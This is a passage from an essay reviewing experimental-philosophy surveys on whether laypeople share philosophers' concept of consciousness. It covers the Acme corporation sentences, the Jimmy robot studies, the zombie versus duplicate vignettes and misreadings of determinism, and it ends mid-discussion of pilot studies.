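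The Mary result is also compatible with Díaz's. Someone can believe that pain is brain activity and that reading about brain activity won't put anyone in pain. Similarly, many philosophers who think everything is physical say that when Mary leaves the room, she gains an ability or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, but doesn't discover a non-physical fact. So the 82% who agreed with the first step of Jackson's argument don't necessarily accept its conclusion.

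Wyrwa thinks the experiments up to 2021 leave open whether laypeople have a concept of phenomenal consciousness. We can test whether someone has the concept of a mammal by using the word, or by pointing at a cow and a lizard. Researchers can't point at phenomenal consciousness, so they choose phrases that *they* associate with it, such as "seeing red", and assume that respondents will make the same association. Wyrwa considers this circular, because the research was supposed to discover what laypeople associate with such phrases.

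He would test every kind of state that philosophers call phenomenal, along with mental states that they don't, and see whether laypeople sort the whole list as philosophers do. Of the 16 papers he reviewed, 11 asked about bodily states such as pain, only four asked about imagination, and none asked about thoughts or the sense of self.

If laypeople matched philosophers across the whole list, that would be good evidence that they have the concept. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because philosophers themselves disagree about part of the list. Wyrwa notes, for example, that whether there is anything it is like to think a thought has long been controversial. Chalmers could also still reply that people might have the concept but not use it when they answer. No single experiment could refute this position, although it gets less convincing each time people fail to use the concept where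 he expected them to. The evidence so far doesn't show whether laypeople have the concept.

### Printing a definition in the survey

Some researchers make up for the lack of a general word by asking only about particular states, such as pain. The most common solution in surveys about AI is to keep a general term and print a definition next to it. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) defined subjective experience for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples.

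A definition can help respondents who would otherwise take "conscious" to mean "awake" or "clever" notice that the question is about something else. Readers of the results can also learn from it what the researchers meant to ask, and so can compare surveys that used different words.

Defining the term for respondents runs into the same shortage of ordinary words for consciousness. A definition of "subjective experience" that relies on the verb "experience" will help people who already use that verb as philosophers do. Others may rely on the examples given with the definition. They could reasonably decide that a robot with a camera on its head perceives the world from a single point of view.

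In the study mentioned earlier, Peressini gave participants a much fuller explanation of what an "experiencer" is. According to the passage Wyrwa quotes, human beings have an "inner life", whereas there is nothing it is like to be a thermostat, a burglar alarm or a bread machine, even though they monitor their surroundings and respond at the right moment. This is about as clear as a short explanation can be, but participants read that three machines have no experiences before they answer anything, which would be a serious flaw in a survey about machine minds. Peressini concluded that laypeople do have a notion of the felt qualities of experience, though they think of these as physical. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, replies that Peressini's data don't undermine the earlier finding that laypeople and philosophers classify mental states differently.

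Including a definition in a survey doesn't show that respondents used it. Botanists classify bananas as berries, but not strawberries. If a survey explained this and then asked how many berries people had eaten that week, many would still count strawberries. Asking whether they had also counted any bananas they ate would make it easy to identify them. To check a definition of consciousness, researchers could ask whether a person in the middle of a vivid dream is having subjective experiences. Anyone who says no has probably gone back to taking "conscious" to mean "awake". Researchers could also give the definition to a random half of the sample and see whether it changes the answers about machines.

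No survey of machine minds seems to have tested its definition in either way. The nearest thing to a test is in Díaz's third study, where the rewritten story began by calling pain a subjective mental state and brain activity an objective physical process. Agreement that brain activity fully explains pain was far lower than before. But Díaz also added that the matter was controversial and didn't test the two changes separately, so the drop may have had nothing to do with a better grasp of what "subjective" means.

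## Asking whether a corporation or a robot sees, feels or regrets

Researchers can avoid using or defining general words like "consciousness" by asking which people, animals or machines can have states that everyone has a name for, such as pain, regret and seeing a colour. If respondents think each has either all of these states or none, they may have the general concept without a word for it. Reuter calls this the "extensional bottom-up strategy", because researchers start from particular states and work up to the general concept.

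### Acme Corporation

In 2008, Knobe and Prinz studied which mental states people attribute to companies. They found that phrases like "Microsoft intends" are common in real texts, but they found no examples that described Microsoft as feeling happy or being in pain.

They then gave people ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., and asked them to rate each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed states that philosophers don't usually consider phenomenal, such as believing that profits will soon rise or wanting to change the corporate image. The other five ascribed states such as feeling excruciating pain or vividly imagining a purple square. Average ratings ran from 5.2 to 6.6 for the first five sentences and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the others.

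Beliefs and pains differ in many ways, so Knobe and Prinz also compared sentences about the same emotion with and without the word "feeling". "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" averaged 6.1, while "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" averaged only 2.8. They got a similar result for being upset (5.3) and feeling upset (1.9). They concluded that people are willing to say a company regrets something but don't believe it can feel regret. If that is right, ordinary speakers already distinguish what a state does from what it is like to be in it, and they use the everyday word "feeling" to mark the difference.

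Knobe and Prinz also thought that people care what a thing is made of, not only how its states work. In another experiment, a sorceress gave a chair a mind, so that it could think, plan and complain when people didn't do as it asked. People gave an average rating of 5.6 when asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair isn't physically much like a human being either, so Knobe and Prinz suggested that people specifically object to attributing feelings to something made up of other agents.

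### Can a company eat a burrito?

Sytsma and Machery proposed a more mundane explanation. As in the earlier example of the company that can't smile, respondents may have noticed only what companies can't do. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they had 22 students rate sentences about ordinary behaviour. "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2 and "Acme Corporation is now napping on the sleeper-sofa" averaged 1.6, while a sentence about building a new factory averaged 6.7. Another 51 students rated Knobe and Prinz's ten sentences, and the gap between the two kinds of sentence was about as wide.

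People don't need a concept of consciousness to find it odd to say that a company eats a burrito. They may have rejected the sentence about pain for a different reason. But people who lacked the concept would probably have given Knobe and Prinz much the same ratings, so we can't conclude from the ratings that people have it.

Knobe and Prinz had anticipated a similar objection. They argued that a company could have a state that works like depression. When cash runs low, one department might warn the others, and they would then stop their projects and reflect on their mistakes. Sytsma and Machery doubted that respondents would imagine any of this about Acme without prompting. They also suspected that people think of depression more concretely, in terms of lost sleep, changed appetite and headaches. Their students rated "Acme Corporation is getting depressed" at 1.9 and "Acme Corporation has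 insomnia" at 2.0.

Sytsma and Machery then supplied the abstract description. Another 48 students read about a stockbroker who defines depression as a drop in activity that allows time to reflect on mistakes, and who says that Acme's departments are in this state. The broker then concludes either that Acme "is depressed" or that it "is feeling depressed". The averages were 4.1 and 4.0, almost exactly the midpoint. Adding "feeling" made no detectable difference, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest one. Sytsma and Machery speculate that students thought the broker was redefining "depressed" and were only partly willing to accept the new definition. A vignette about a machine with "a state that plays the role of pain" will probably get the same reaction.

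The regret sentences had a simpler fault, because only the one without "feeling" specified what the regret was about. Sytsma and Machery reversed this, so that only the sentence with "feeling" specified it.

| Sentence | Study | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision. | Knobe and Prinz | 6.1 |
| Acme Corp. is feeling regret. | Knobe and Prinz | 2.8 |
| Acme Corporation regrets. | Sytsma and Machery | 3.2 |
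| Acme Corporation is feeling regret about its recent decision. | Sytsma and Machery | 3.9 |

The version with "feeling" was now rated slightly higher, although the difference could be due to chance. But the new test is as unbalanced as the old one, because "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a complete sentence. Across the two studies, "feeling" still seems to lower the rating, from 6.1 to 3.9 when both sentences mention the decision. This comparison is unreliable, however, because the two studies had different respondents.

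Adam Arico tested the question better by including all the combinations in one experiment. As Reuter describes them, Arico's sentences were about either McDonald's or a man called Donald, with or without the word "feeling" and with or without "about the court's ruling". Including "feeling" didn't affect how natural the sentences sounded, but mentioning the ruling had a large effect. People found it stranger to say that McDonald's was upset than that Donald was, but mainly when the sentence gave no reason. So the gap between 6.1 and 2.8 was probably due to the words "its recent decision".

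People who accept "Acme regrets its decision" may mean that the directors regret it, rather than the company. When Phelan, Arico and Nichols asked people to replace the company's name with a pronoun, people were more likely to choose a plural one if the sentence ascribed a mental state. This was true of beliefs and intentions as well as feelings.

### Comparing things that behave alike

This criticism led Sytsma and Machery to require that differences in ability not explain people's answers. To meet this condition, researchers should describe two things as behaviourally and functionally equivalent, then see whether people still attribute experiences to only one of them.

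The second thing also has to be unlike a person, or respondents will treat it as one. Sytsma and Machery give the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek*, who acts so human that people would probably ascribe the same states to him as to anyone else. A company, however, is too unlike a person, so they chose a simple robot that doesn't look human, performing a task that a human could perform in the same way.

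They admit that this only reduces the problem. A respondent can read that a robot and a student both moved a box and still assume that the student could do many things the robot couldn't. The vignette makes the two equivalent for a few minutes in one room, which is much less than philosophers mean by functional equivalence.

Forstmann and Burgmer asked adults to imagine a machine that had made a 100% identical copy of a hamster. Participants rated how far various descriptions applied to the original and to the copy, including having a scar, knowing when it was time to eat, and being afraid of a laboratory intern called Mike. On a 7-point scale, ratings for the mental descriptions were 1.15 points lower for the copy than for the original, though still above the midpoint. Forstmann and Burgmer excluded anyone who also rated the copy lower on physical features, because these people had apparently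 not accepted that it was identical. Few studies of machines check in this way whether respondents believe the equivalence they have read about. However, the analysis combined knowledge and fear, so we can't tell whether people doubted the copy's feelings in particular.

### Jimmy the robot

Sytsma and Machery's robot, Jimmy, had a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Its picture was based on Shakey, a late-1960s robot from the Stanford Research Institute. In the colour story, Jimmy is in a room with several boxes that differ only in colour. Someone tells it to put the red one in front of the door, and it does. In the pain story, Jimmy gets an electric shock and avoids its source. Other participants read the same stories about Timmy, a normal undergraduate.

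Each participant read one story and answered one question, such as "Did Jimmy see red?", on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). A total of 671 people completed the survey online. Sytsma and Machery excluded 68, some because their personal details were incomplete and others because their comments showed a misunderstanding, such as taking "see red" to mean "get angry" or thinking that somebody was operating the robot by remote control. That left 372 philosophers and 231 untrained respondents. "Philosopher" here means anyone with some graduate training in philosophy or an undergraduate major in it, finished or not. The results were no different when only people with graduate training counted as philosophers.

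| Question | Philosophers' average | Untrained respondents' average |
|---|---|---|
| Did the human see red? | 5.90 | 5.98 |
| Did the human feel pain? | 6.44 | 6.15 |
| Did the robot see red? | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| Did the robot feel pain? | 2.02 | 2.54 |

The two groups agreed about the human and denied that the robot felt pain, but they disagreed about whether it saw red. Untrained respondents mostly said yes, while the philosophers' average fell a little below the midpoint. Sytsma and Machery concluded that philosophers, unlike ordinary people, put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category, as states that a simple robot lacks.

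The table supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Philosophers also rated the robot's seeing higher than its pain, by about a point and a half. That gap is smaller than the one among untrained respondents, but far larger than chance would produce in groups of nearly a hundred. Philosophers' answers about seeing also varied widely, so their average of 3.48 probably reflects disagreement more than a shared, mild denial that the robot sees.

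Nobody answered about both states, so the experiment can't show how many individuals would say that Jimmy saw red and felt nothing. Misunderstandings were also detectable only if people mentioned them in a comment, so the averages still include anyone who pictured a man with a remote control but didn't say so.

### Pleasant, unpleasant and neutral states

Sytsma and Machery first proposed that untrained respondents sort mental states by valence, meaning whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. On this account, people resist ascribing pain to a robot because pain is unpleasant, but they are willing to say it sees a red box because seeing one is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

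They tested this with an emotion and a smell. Untrained respondents tended to deny that Jimmy felt anger (3.06) and were neutral on whether it smelled banana (3.89). This result is less clear than the one for red and pain, and the statistical analysis found no reliable difference between the two states. They then gave 177 students a story about one of three smells. The students were again neutral about banana (4.11) and vomit (4.15), but inclined to agree that Jimmy smelled isoamyl acetate (5.31), a chemical few of them would have had feelings about.

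Isoamyl acetate is the main source of the smell of bananas. So the students gave different answers about roughly the same smell depending on its name, which fits the valence explanation. But a chemical name also suggests chemical detection, which people know machines can do. Someone might think that a smoke alarm can smell smoke, in a loose sense, without considering whether smoke is pleasant.

Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan defended a view closer to this second one. In two experiments on smells and felt emotions, they found that what people ascribed to a simple robot depended on their assumptions about its functions, not on valence. They argued that Sytsma and Machery had therefore learned something about how people think of robots, but not about how people classify experiences.

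Sytsma himself gave up the valence explanation in 2012 after further experiments. He now proposes that ordinary people think of colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. On this view, people think the red is on the box, where a robot with a camera can see it, but that a metal arm contains no pain for the robot to feel. This fits the earlier finding that most people think a wounded soldier can have a pain he doesn't feel. If Sytsma is right, his proposal also changes what the robot question measures, because people who say that Jimmy saw red are thinking mainly about the box and may not have considered whether there was anything it was like to be Jimmy.

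### Two ways to see red

Critics have focused on the word "see". To see red can mean to have a visual experience of red, or only to use light to tell red things from other things, which Jimmy clearly does. Respondents who took "see" in the second sense could fully share the philosophers' concept and still answer yes.

Peressini's worry about experiencers makes this reading more likely, because people who don't think a robot can have experiences are left with only the thinner sense. In *There is nothing it is like to see red*, Peressini argues more generally that what it is like is a property of the whole creature, and that philosophers are wrong to attribute it to single states. If so, asking about redness and pain one at a time is a poor way to find out whether respondents think something is conscious at all.

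One way to test the ambiguity is to change the verb. In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the Jimmy experiment across cultures and found that "experienced red" got much the same ratings as "saw red". This counts against the critics, but not heavily, because a respondent who takes "see" to mean only detecting a color can take "experience" the same way.

Fiala, Arico and Nichols suspected that respondents had said the robot Jimmy "saw" red because they had no better word. Jimmy obviously did something with the colour of the boxes, and respondents could only acknowledge this by agreeing that it saw red. Sytsma doubts that respondents were so restricted, since they could have chosen a number near the middle of the scale and were also given a chance to explain their answers. Few of them wrote anything about information processing.

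Fiala and his colleagues offered people more options. Participants read about Jimmy or Timmy moving a green box and picked every statement that seemed right to them from this list, with the name changed to suit the story:

- Jimmy detected green.
- Jimmy saw green.
- Jimmy located the green box.
- Jimmy identified the green box.
- Jimmy moved the red box.

The last statement tested whether participants had read the story properly. Of the remaining participants, 7 of 25 (28%) said the robot saw green, compared with 16 of 28 (57%) who said the human did.

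The odd result is the one for the human, Timmy. He is a normal student who has just found the green box by looking for it, yet 43% of people did not pick "Timmy saw green", and half of those people did not pick "detected" either. Sytsma concluded that something about the list was putting people off. The first two statements mention a colour and the others a box, so "saw green" may have sounded slightly wrong next to "located the green box". People may also have thought that "detected" and "saw" meant the same and chosen only the first. The samples were small, and Fiala and his colleagues hadn't excluded people with philosophical training.

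Sytsma ran the test four more times with untrained respondents, changing one thing at a time. The target box was now blue because some respondents had taken "see red" to mean anger.

1. With the statements worded as before and 90 participants, 42% said that Jimmy saw blue, and 67.5% that Timmy did.
2. When the first two statements also mentioned "the blue box", slightly more than half of those who read about Jimmy said that it saw the box.
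3. When "saw" came first in the list and "detected" fourth, the share rose again. It was now about the same as the share who said that Jimmy detected the box.
4. When Sytsma removed "detected" altogether, a clear majority said that Jimmy saw the box. The test statistic he reports corresponds to 44 people out of 64, or 69%.

Even in the last version, when respondents could have said only that Jimmy located and identified the box, most also said that it saw the box. So a shortage of words can't fully explain the original result.

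But Sytsma measures success by whether more than half of the participants chose "saw", and it isn't obvious why half should be the standard, since people ticking boxes on a list aren't choosing at random. A better standard is how often participants chose "saw" for Timmy, the human, because nobody doubts that he saw the box. In the first of the four studies, the share who chose "saw" was still about 25 percentage points lower for the robot than for Timmy. So some respondents were willing to say that a student saw the box but not that a robot did, even though the two had behaved identically. This is what we would expect if a minority of untrained people understand "saw" in the experiential sense. The large shifts between versions also show how much an untrained respondent's answer depends on which other answers are offered.

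### Getting respondents to think harder

Brian Talbot objected that the answers were snap judgements. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower, deliberate thinking, and Talbot argued that only deliberate thinking would be evidence about whether consciousness is hard to explain. Perhaps people would notice that seeing and feeling pain have something in common if they stopped to think.

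Sytsma describes three studies that he and Machery published in reply, in *On the Relevance of Folk Intuitions* (2011). The first two used the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people immediately think of ten cents. The answer is five, and people who get it have usually stopped to check.

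In the first study, participants answered the question about Jimmy and then took the test. Most said that Jimmy saw blue, and their scores did not correlate with their answers. In the second study, participants took the test first, so that its problems would put the more reflective ones in a careful frame of mind. Most of those who solved at least one problem also said that Jimmy saw blue. In the third study, Sytsma and Machery printed the story badly to make it hard to read, because earlier research had suggested that people think more carefully when reading is difficult. Most participants again said that Jimmy saw blue.

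This is decent evidence that people don't say "Jimmy saw blue" just because they are in a hurry. It doesn't show that they would still say it after considering whether a camera gives a robot experiences. Someone can be good at catching arithmetical slips without ever having wondered about that, and a poor photocopy makes people read more carefully but doesn't necessarily make them think harder about the philosophical question. All three studies also asked only about seeing, and researchers would have to ask about pain as well to find out whether reflection makes people's answers about the two more alike. Talbot dismissed both kinds of evidence in the title of his next reply, *The irrelevance of dispositions and difficulty to intuitions about the "hard problem" of consciousness* (2012).

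Fiala, Arico and Nichols gave a different account of what slower thinking does. They believe that we automatically treat something as an agent if it has a face, responds to us or moves purposefully, and that this inclines us to ascribe many kinds of mental states to it, including pain. Jimmy has at least two of these features, so they reason that people who deny it feels pain must have overruled their first impulse through deliberate thought. They suggest that these people remember the cultural platitude that robots have no pain or emotions.

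They expected the platitude to make people deny that robots see, too. Sytsma answers that the platitude doesn't mention seeing. Many films show robots that see well but have no feelings, so a respondent who just repeats the platitude will say that Jimmy saw red and felt no pain, which is the pattern in the experiment. People could therefore give these answers from memory, without consulting any concept of consciousness, whether a philosopher's or their own.

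### How much plain words can do

The wording at least partly works as intended, since people with no training can answer the robot question and have given much the same answer in study after study. The split between seeing and pain doesn't depend on Jimmy, either. Reuter describes work by Weisman and colleagues, who had each participant rate a single thing, such as a beetle or a robot, for a long list of mental states. Ratings for seeing went together with those for remembering and making choices, while ratings for pain went with those for hunger and fear.

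But the critics who say that "see" has two senses could accept all of this. They need a question in plain words that can only be about experience. Reuter points to a promising one, about dreaming or vivid imagining. In several studies, people have grouped these with states like pain more than they group ordinary seeing with them. When you dream of a red box, there is no box to detect, so a question about dreaming is hard to take in the thin sense. Reuter suggests that people may regard colour experiences as similar to pain, but only when they attend to what is going on inside them and not to the coloured thing in front of them. If he is right, Sytsma and Machery's respondents may have had something like the philosophers' concept but no reason to use it.

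It would be hard to ask respondents whether Jimmy dreams. They would presumably say that a machine with a camera and wheels doesn't, and they would be right whether or not it has experiences when it is switched on. To ask the question fairly, a researcher would have to describe a robot that can produce images with its camera off and explain how it does this in enough detail for respondents to have an opinion, which would make the vignette a technical description again.

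Plain words can make up for respondents' lack of philosophical vocabulary, but not for their lack of knowledge about the machine. Respondents are told that Jimmy has a camera and moves the right box, but not what happens in between. A programmer might imagine software that compares numbers from the camera with a stored range of values for "blue". Somebody else might imagine something like an eye with something like a mind behind it. Both could say that Jimmy saw the box while having different robots in mind.

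## How respondents fill in a machine they cannot picture

Writers leave out most of what is true in a story, and readers supply it from what they already know, as the programmer and the other reader did when they pictured different things inside Jimmy. Fischer and Sytsma summarise the psychology in *Zombie Intuitions*. The word "tomato" brings the colour red to mind within a quarter of a second. "The mechanic checked" calls up a car inspection, which neither "mechanic" nor "checked" does alone. Speakers count on this, so they mention a tomato's colour if it is green but not if it is red. When a guess clashes with the rest of the text, readers can usually drop it within a second.

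Filling in missing details works well for vignettes about people. Readers of Jill's story knew without being told that she has hands and that the necklace belonged to somebody else. But no respondent has met a computer that simulates a human brain, so they have to base their picture of it on the nearest thing they know, which may be a laptop, a chatbot or a robot in a film. The vignette rarely includes anything that would correct the guess. When Sytsma asked people why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical and non-biological.

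In a 2010 study, Bryce Huebner varied a character's body and the contents of its head separately. Each participant judged one of four characters: a human with a human brain, a human with a computer's central processor, a robot with a human brain, or a robot with a processor. Participants used a 5-point scale to say whether the character had a certain belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and whether it felt pain. The belief ratings didn't differ reliably between the four characters. For pain, the ordinary human scored higher than each of the other three, which didn't differ reliably from one another.

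People disagreed about the mixed cases. Of the 25 who judged the human with a processor, 11 agreed that he felt pain, 8 disagreed and 6 did neither. For the robot with a human brain, 9 agreed, 7 disagreed and 7 did neither. One reader may imagine the processor wired to every nerve in the body while another imagines a calculator in a skull, and their answers about pain could differ for that reason alone.

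A second experiment asked whether the character felt happy when it got what it wanted. Scientific American reported that people were unwilling to say this of the robot, and that a human-looking body made them more willing to ascribe feelings regardless of what was in the head. The published figures support this account less clearly. For the robot with a processor, answers didn't differ reliably from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither. People weren't reliably less willing to ascribe happiness to the robot with a human brain than to the ordinary human. With fewer than 30 people per character, the study can't separate the effect of the body from that of the brain very well, but respondents seem to have used both as clues.

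### Zombies and duplicates

Huebner changed the description itself, whereas Fischer and Sytsma changed only one word. They studied the philosophical zombie, a physical copy of a person that has no experiences. Chalmers's zombie argument relies on our being able to conceive of such a copy, and Fischer and Sytsma suspected that the word "zombie" helped people do so.

One proposed mechanism is linguistic salience bias. A word with several related senses activates the features of its most common sense, even when the speaker means another one. Readers then have to suppress the features that don't fit. Suppression fails when only some of the features fit, because features that usually occur together keep reactivating each other. For example, to understand "zombie" as philosophers use it, readers have to drop the rotting body but keep the lack of experience.

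The *Supplementary Materials for Zombie Intuitions* report the preliminary studies. Two coders classified sentences containing "zombie" from the American corpus that Reuter used for his word counts. About 81% of the uses they could classify meant the monster from films, and 0.3% meant the philosophers' zombie. Other participants rated being incapable of conscious experience and moving stiffly as about equally typical of zombies. They also rated feeling hungry as typical, so the stereotype contradicts itself.

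A description can also evoke a stereotype without naming it. People found it implausible that beings that "have rotting bodies and attack and eat humans" have experiences, but plausible for beings that "move slowly and have lifeless faces". Taken literally, the descriptions suggest the opposite, since sharks attack and eat humans and presumably feel something. Fischer and Sytsma infer that readers recognised the first description as a zombie and therefore assumed a lack of experience. Similarly, a metal body and a flat voice may be enough to make respondents think of a film robot, even if the researcher avoids the word "robot".

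A pilot with 58 people showed that the main study couldn't just ask whether a physical duplicate without conscious experiences is conceivable. Participants read about such a duplicate, then rated whether the story was contradictory and whether such duplicates were conceivable. People who understood both terms should have tended to accept one and reject the other, but the two ratings were almost unrelated. About a quarter of participants were neutral on both, and another quarter either accepted both or rejected both.

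Fischer and Sytsma therefore asked people to imagine the case and say what would be true in it. In the vignette, future scientists scan a person's body and brain and build an exact physical copy, molecule by molecule. The copy behaves just like that person, but "all is dark inside". Half the participants read about a "zombie", a word put in quotation marks when it first appeared to signal a special sense. The others read about a "duplicate". The story never said outright that the being had no experiences, because participants might then have repeated that sentence back without combining it with the rest of the story.

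Of 638 eligible people, 247 passed an attention check and got neither of two comprehension questions wrong. The questions were whether the being had a brain just like the original person's and whether it behaved differently. To analyse who could conceive of a philosophical zombie, Fischer and Sytsma kept only the 188 who answered both questions correctly, leaving out people who had answered "neither agree nor disagree". The table shows how many of the 188 denied that the being was conscious, on each of four wordings.

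| Statement that participants rejected | "Zombie" (93 people) | "Duplicate" (95 people) |
|---|---|---|
| It would be capable of having conscious experiences. | 32.3% | 20.0% |
| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings and emotions. | 39.8% | 20.0% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings and sensations. | 31.2% | 15.8% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it. | 31.2% | 22.1% |

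The difference was statistically significant for the first three statements. The fourth is the philosophers' own phrase, and Fischer and Sytsma think many participants didn't understand it. In the earlier studies, an unusually large share of people chose the neutral midpoint for it.

The word "zombie" also made people more willing to agree that the being would have a rotting body and attack and eat humans, even though this contradicted the story. Careless reading doesn't explain the word's effect, because the effect was no smaller among careful readers. On the first three statements, the word shifted the average rating by about 0.65 points among people who failed a check and by 0.82 among those who passed them all.

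Fischer and Sytsma conclude that up to half of the judgements that seem to show philosophical zombies are conceivable come from the word "zombie". They also conclude that most laypeople can't conceive of a philosophical zombie in the way the argument requires, since only 15–20% make the judgement when the word isn't used.

### The critics

Chalmers, in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, finds the result unsurprising. "Zombie" means a being without consciousness, so respondents read five times in the zombie version that the duplicate isn't conscious, but find only one hint of this in the other version. He would answer "No, by definition" if asked whether a zombie duplicate of himself would be conscious, but "Yes, of course!" if asked simply about a duplicate, because he thinks a physical duplicate of him would have experiences in any world much like ours. Neither question is about whether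 a duplicate without consciousness is conceivable. He adds that philosophers made the argument for years using labels such as "imitation man", and it seemed no less effective.

This is partly right, since anyone who takes "zombie" to mean "non-conscious duplicate" is right to call it non-conscious. But that is the philosophers' definition, which the participants hadn't been given, and no definition explains the rotting bodies. The word plainly brought in some unwanted associations. The experiment can't show how much of the effect on judgments of consciousness came from these associations and how much from people reasonably taking the word as information.

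Michelle Liu, in *All is Dark Inside*, accepts that the word has an effect but thinks this is harmless, since philosophers can state the argument without the word. She disputes the second conclusion because "all is dark inside" is a metaphor, and nothing in the vignette indicates that it refers to experience. "Dark" can also mean sinister, gloomy or mysterious. Chalmers used the same phrase, but only after saying literally that a zombie has no conscious experience. Participants who did not understand the metaphor would have ignored it and naturally said that an exact copy of a person is conscious.

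Fischer and Sytsma's data support Liu. In a preliminary study, people thought it plausible that beings that "are alive but where everything is dark inside" have experiences, and Fischer and Sytsma suggest that they took the phrase to mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". They answer the objection in advance by citing Peressini, who used literal wording. Only 8% and 12% of his students accepted two descriptions of a person who loses or lacks "inner experience" with no outward change. Liu replies that Peressini asked what was *possible*, and students may have taken this to mean possible under the laws of nature, which isn't what the zombie argument is about. She suggests trying "the lights are on but nobody is home" and checking what respondents take the metaphor to mean. Her objection doesn't undermine the gap between the two conditions, because both groups read the same metaphor, but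 the 15–20% figure is probably too low.

Keith Frankish, in *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, is friendlier to the study. He thinks consciousness is physical and would be glad to see the word "zombie" disappear from the debate, because it makes people picture a monster that feels nothing. But he suspects that "duplicate" is biased too. The zombie argument needs a *bare* duplicate, which shares a person's physical properties and has no others. Readers may instead imagine a *rich* one, which also has whatever normally comes along with those properties. Conceiving of a bare duplicate is like conceiving of a copy of fire that doesn't burn. If people think of experience as something the brain gives off, they will call a rich duplicate conscious but might still say that a bare one isn't.

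Frankish's distinction also matters for surveys about machines. Functionalists and Chalmers would both say yes if asked whether a perfect simulation of a brain *would* be conscious, but Chalmers would be thinking of a rich simulation, to which laws of nature add experience. Their answers would look the same in a survey that recorded only the yes.

The introduction to the *Symposium on Fischer & Sytsma’s “Zombie Intuitions”* mentions the practical difficulty behind much of the exchange between Fischer and Sytsma and their commentators. If a vignette states the strange feature outright, respondents can repeat it without thinking, but if it only hints at the feature, they may miss it. A survey about machines has the same problem when it stipulates that the machine works just as a brain does.

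### Misreading determinism

Researchers have measured this kind of misreading most carefully in studies of free will. The technical idea there is determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature allow only one possible future. Compatibilists think people could have free will in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists disagree. Each side has claimed that ordinary people agree with it and has explained away the other's survey results as respondents' misunderstanding.

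Nahmias and Murray (2011), in *Experimental Philosophy on Free Will*, argued that many people who seem to be incompatibilists think determinism prevents beliefs and desires from affecting what people do, a mistake they called bypassing. For example, John decides to have French fries in Nichols and Knobe's deterministic Universe A. His liking for fries can be one of the causes of his decision, and if he had hated them he might have ordered something else. Someone who thinks John would have had the fries whatever he wanted is assuming that his desires had no effect, and no incompatibilist philosopher thinks determinism implies that. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, argued that people who seem to be compatibilists often imagine that the deterministic world still contains some chance.

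Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis then tested for both mistakes, and for fatalism, in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*. One group read about Universe A, and another read about a supercomputer that predicts a bank robbery 45 years ahead. Each participant rated four statements designed to catch one of the mistakes. The first column counts anyone who agreed with at least one of the four. The other two columns use a milder standard based on each person's average answer.

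| Misreading | Example | Universe A, any statement | Universe A, average | Supercomputer, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | What people want and believe has no effect on what they do. | 98% | 91% | 43% |
| Fatalism | John will eat French fries no matter what. | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion of chance | There was a slight chance that John could have chosen not to have them. | 67% | 57% | 71% |

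By the strict standard, 475 of 585 participants (81%) across both stories made the mistake they were tested for, and by the milder one, 409 (70%) did. They had all already passed the usual comprehension check. For Universe A, this asked whether everything that happens there "is completely caused by what happened before it", which nearly repeats the story's first sentence. Only about 6% had failed the check.

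The figure for bypassing in Universe A is probably too high. One of the four statements used to measure it was that it's "not up to John" whether to eat fries. Many incompatibilists deliberately hold this view, so agreeing with the statement may express a belief about free will rather than a misunderstanding of determinism. The rates also depend heavily on the story and the test. In five studies reported in Feltz and Millan's *An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (2015), people on the whole did tell determinism from fatalism.

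The mistakes were related to people's answers about free will. In Universe A, people who mistakenly thought that chance played a role were far more likely to say that someone there could have free will (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match). In the supercomputer story, people who thought the robber's wants made no difference were less likely to say that he acted freely (−0.53). The causation could partly run the other way, since someone who is already sure that John is free may conclude that he could have skipped the fries. Agreement with fatalism was among the most common mistakes, but it had no detectable relation to the answers.

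If respondents' mistakes are ignored, 76% of those who read about the supercomputer said that the robber acted of his own free will. In Universe A, 50% answered in favor of free will and 42% against. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that neither result supports compatibilists or their opponents, because most of the people who gave these answers weren't judging a deterministic world. They extend this conclusion to earlier studies that used the same stories, including the ones by Nahmias and by Nichols and Knobe that began this debate.

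In a follow-up study, *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer tested each participant for all three mistakes using seven standard vignettes. Of 556 people, 16 (3%) drew all three correct inferences and 190 (34%) drew none.

In a blog post, *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Joshua Knobe objects to treating such answers as a fault in the surveys. He argues that researchers have found something interesting about how people see human action, even if it isn't what they were looking for. Samuel Murray replied in a comment that participants tend to contradict themselves. If someone says that John will eat fries no matter what, but also that there was a slight chance he wouldn't, those answers don't reveal an unusual theory of action. Murray seems to be right about people who give both answers. Knobe's suggestion is more plausible for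 people who make only one of the "mistakes" and stick to it.

Determinism takes two or three plain sentences to describe, and respondents don't need to know any science to follow them. A machine whose internal states match a brain's takes more explaining, so there is little reason to expect people to misread it less often than determinism.

### Why a pilot study isn't enough

A researcher who worries about misreading might first test the vignette on a separate group. Suppose that 60% of the pilot group understand it, and that 32% of the main sample then say that the machine is conscious. The researcher can't conclude from these figures that about a third of people who understand the case think the machine is conscious.

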